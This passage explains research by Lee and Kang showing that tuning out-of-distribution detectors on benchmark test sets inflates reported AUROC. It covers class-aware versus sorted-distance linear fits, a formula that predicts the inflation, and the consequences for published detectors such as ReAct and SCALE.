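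The number of fitted weights explains little of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the 13 channels but enlarged the network combining them from 13 weights to about 540,000. The reported AUROC rose from 92.09% to 93.36% and the AUROC on unseen sets fell from 90.15% to 89.81%, so inflation grew by 1.61 points. Switching to whitened features increased it by 5.32 points with at most 2,048 weights.

It matters more whether the fitted rule can use the class an image is near. Many of the iNaturalist plants probably lie close to the few flower classes in ImageNet, such as daisy. A rule that uses the class can learn to flag anything near daisy, and it will wrongly flag few ImageNet test images, because only one in a thousand is a daisy. This rule also works on the half of the plants not used for fitting, but it doesn't help detect woven cloth or an unfamiliar seal.

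Lee and Kang tested this by fitting the same kind of linear model to the same numbers in two arrangements. One listed an image's distances to all 1,000 classes in a fixed class order. The other sorted these distances from smallest to largest, which hides which class each distance belongs to. Both lists also included the squared length of the whitened features.

| Input to the linear fit | Reported AUROC (%) | AUROC on unseen sets (%) | Inflation (points) |
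|---|---|---|---|
| Distances in class order | 98.44 | 90.11 | 8.33 |
| Distances sorted by size | 92.05 | 88.94 | 3.11 |

The fit with class order inflated the scores more on all 11 networks, and on all six architectures in the CIFAR-100 version of the experiment. Class order has some value, since the fit that used it also did slightly better on unseen ImageNet outliers. But that lead reversed when Lee and Kang changed how they chose the strength of the penalty on large weights, while the difference in inflation remained.

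They also derived a formula for the gap. Let Δ_t be the arrow from the average ImageNet image to the average image of outlier set t, in the whitened space. A linear fit that has seen set t scores images along Δ_t. A fit that has seen only the other sets scores them along the average of the other arrows, which lies at some angle θ_t to Δ_t. If ID images and outliers form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the loss of separation, in standard deviations, is

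‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

Suppose the arrow is 3 units long and the angle is 60°. The first fit separates the groups by 3 standard deviations and the second by 1.5, which correspond to AUROCs of 98.3% and 85.6%. If the arrows were parallel, the two AUROCs would be equal. In the experiments, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that don't identify the class and 0.42 for inputs that do. The outlier sets therefore differ from ImageNet in much the same way when a rule uses only the distances to the classes, but in quite different ways when it uses which classes are near.

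Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. The formula needs only the fitting images, so a researcher could estimate the inflation before testing on unseen sets.

### What this implies for gains on the four-set benchmark

Lee and Kang left SUN and Places out of their ImageNet experiments and fitted their own rules instead of checking how earlier papers had tuned theirs. Their results therefore can't show that any particular published gain is inflated, but they do give some idea of how large such inflation could be.

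Large gains from detectors with one or two constants are probably real. In Lee and Kang's experiment, tuning one constant on each test set lowered FPR95 by about 2 points compared with tuning it on other sets, far less than ReAct's lead of nearly 27 points over the energy score. ReAct also keeps its lead in AUROC when tuned on noise.

Leads of a point or two, such as SCALE's over ASH, are less reliable, because a tuning advantage for either detector could produce or hide a gap that small. The four-set benchmark has no designated validation outliers, so a reader has to check each paper to see how the constants were chosen.

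Methods that learn many weights from outliers need to be tested on datasets they did not learn from. The router in Voyager comes close to meeting this requirement, because it learned from web images rather than the four test sets. DART is closer to the opposite, because in its main experiments it adapts to outliers from one set at a time.

Holding out one set at a time would also be a weak check on the four-set benchmark, because SUN and Places overlap heavily. Fitting a rule on Places effectively fits it on SUN too, so a fair test would have to hold out both.

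The size of the inflation also depends on how many outlier sets a benchmark has. When Lee and Kang fitted the distances in class order on one other set, AUROC on unseen sets was 84.80%, and with four other sets it was 90.11% and still rising. A benchmark with 20 varied outlier sets might show much less inflation. But a user whose outliers look like none of the benchmark's sets could see a larger drop in AUROC than these figures show.

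Neither protocol prevents a subtler kind of tuning, which happens in the choice of formula. Researchers have tested new detectors on the same four sets since 2021, and a formula that does badly on them is less likely to be published. The choice of formula is therefore partly fitted to plants, scenes and textures, even if the published detector has no constants. Lee and Kang checked a small part of this for VarRatio by varying two numbers in its formula and picking the best values on the test sets. AUROC rose by only 0.54 points on average. They had already chosen the formula, so this result doesn't measure how much that choice was fitted to the benchmark.
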